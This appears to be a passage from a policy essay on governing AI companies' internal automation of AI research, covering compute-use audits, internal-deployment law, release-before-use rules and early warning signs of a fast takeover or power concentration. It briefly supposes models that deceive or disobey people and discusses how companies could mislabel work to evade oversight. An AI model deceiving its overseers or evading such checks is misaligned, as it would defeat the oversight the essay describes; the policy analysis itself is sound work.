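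Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose regularly how they use their compute and an independent auditor to check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. In a longer version on the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say companies would log every job on their chips, including who ran it, which model it used and for how many hours. They admit that a company under pressure could find ways around the basic system, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to reveal one use's share of compute rising from half to two-thirds.

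A company could also report accurate hours under misleading labels, for example by calling a project safety research when it mainly makes the model more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because serving outside customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

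### What the law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a company can do that without revealing how much research its AI does. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases.

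Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view. But Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not cover internal AI research well enough or do not specify what companies must measure. They want governments to consider standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, and how companies decide to give AI a larger role. Governments could also require outside evaluations before a company uses a model internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the United States does at nuclear power stations. Senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic helped write Chan and Winter's paper, so these ideas have some support inside the industry.

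They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. A rule meant to detect centralisation could then help cause it. Publishing the reasons for each intervention and giving several independent bodies access to the data would make that harder.

Patel suggests a simpler rule, under which a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Brinton similarly wants laboratories to use only publicly released models for their own research. Either rule would let outsiders test the models used to build the next generation, instead of relying on the company's reports about them.

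Patel argues that if a model is too dangerous for the public, letting it build a more powerful one is even more dangerous. This is persuasive when the danger is that the model might deceive or disobey people, but less so when a user might ask for help with a biological weapon, since a laboratory can choose its staff but not its billion customers. Patel would let companies take time to add safeguards first, and would allow public models to refuse to help with advanced AI research. Those exceptions make the rule safer, but they would prevent outsiders from testing the skills that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

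### Which signs would come early enough

Many of the 14 proposed measures record automation that has already happened. AI could also take over almost all research without speeding it up much if one remaining task, such as choosing what to work on, still needed a person. Once AI could do that task too, progress might accelerate dramatically even though the measurements had changed only slightly.

Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate how fast this could happen if AI did all AI research and shortages of chips and data did not hold it back. On their central estimates, software takes 4.5 months to double in quality the first time, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months and, by the same arithmetic, twice as fast after nine and a half. Anyone who waited for the pace to double before acting would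 have about seven months before it reached ten times the starting pace. METR's study of Anthropic alone lasted 11 weeks, and legal and physical safeguards can take years to put in place.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, since a shortage of chips could slow everything down. But governments cannot safely assume they will have time to reach the 88% certainty of the earlier example. They may have to start preparing at 43% or less, with measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger never came, such as training independent inspectors and giving courts good AI tools. More drastic steps, such as pausing work at a data centre, could wait for a threshold that everyone had agreed in advance.

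Falling wages would probably come too late to warn of a fast takeover, because employers need time to reorganise even when AI can do the work. People might find out that they could no longer switch providers only when every provider cut them off, which would also be too late. A very large margin over rivals might appear just weeks before the leader could use it, and the leader would have good reason to hide it.

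The lag between a company's internal and public models should start to grow earlier, because the company has to hold back at least one model before it can get several generations ahead. Changes in how it divides its chips could also come early, since large training runs need months of planning. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be, so inspectors who saw it could get some warning before the company finished training the model.

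Government purchases may give the earliest warning of control by a few people. Before a state can do without soldiers, it has to order autonomous weapons, test them and decide who can command them. Inspectors could check whether those contracts provide for a person who can refuse an order, while the army still depends on soldiers to carry orders out.
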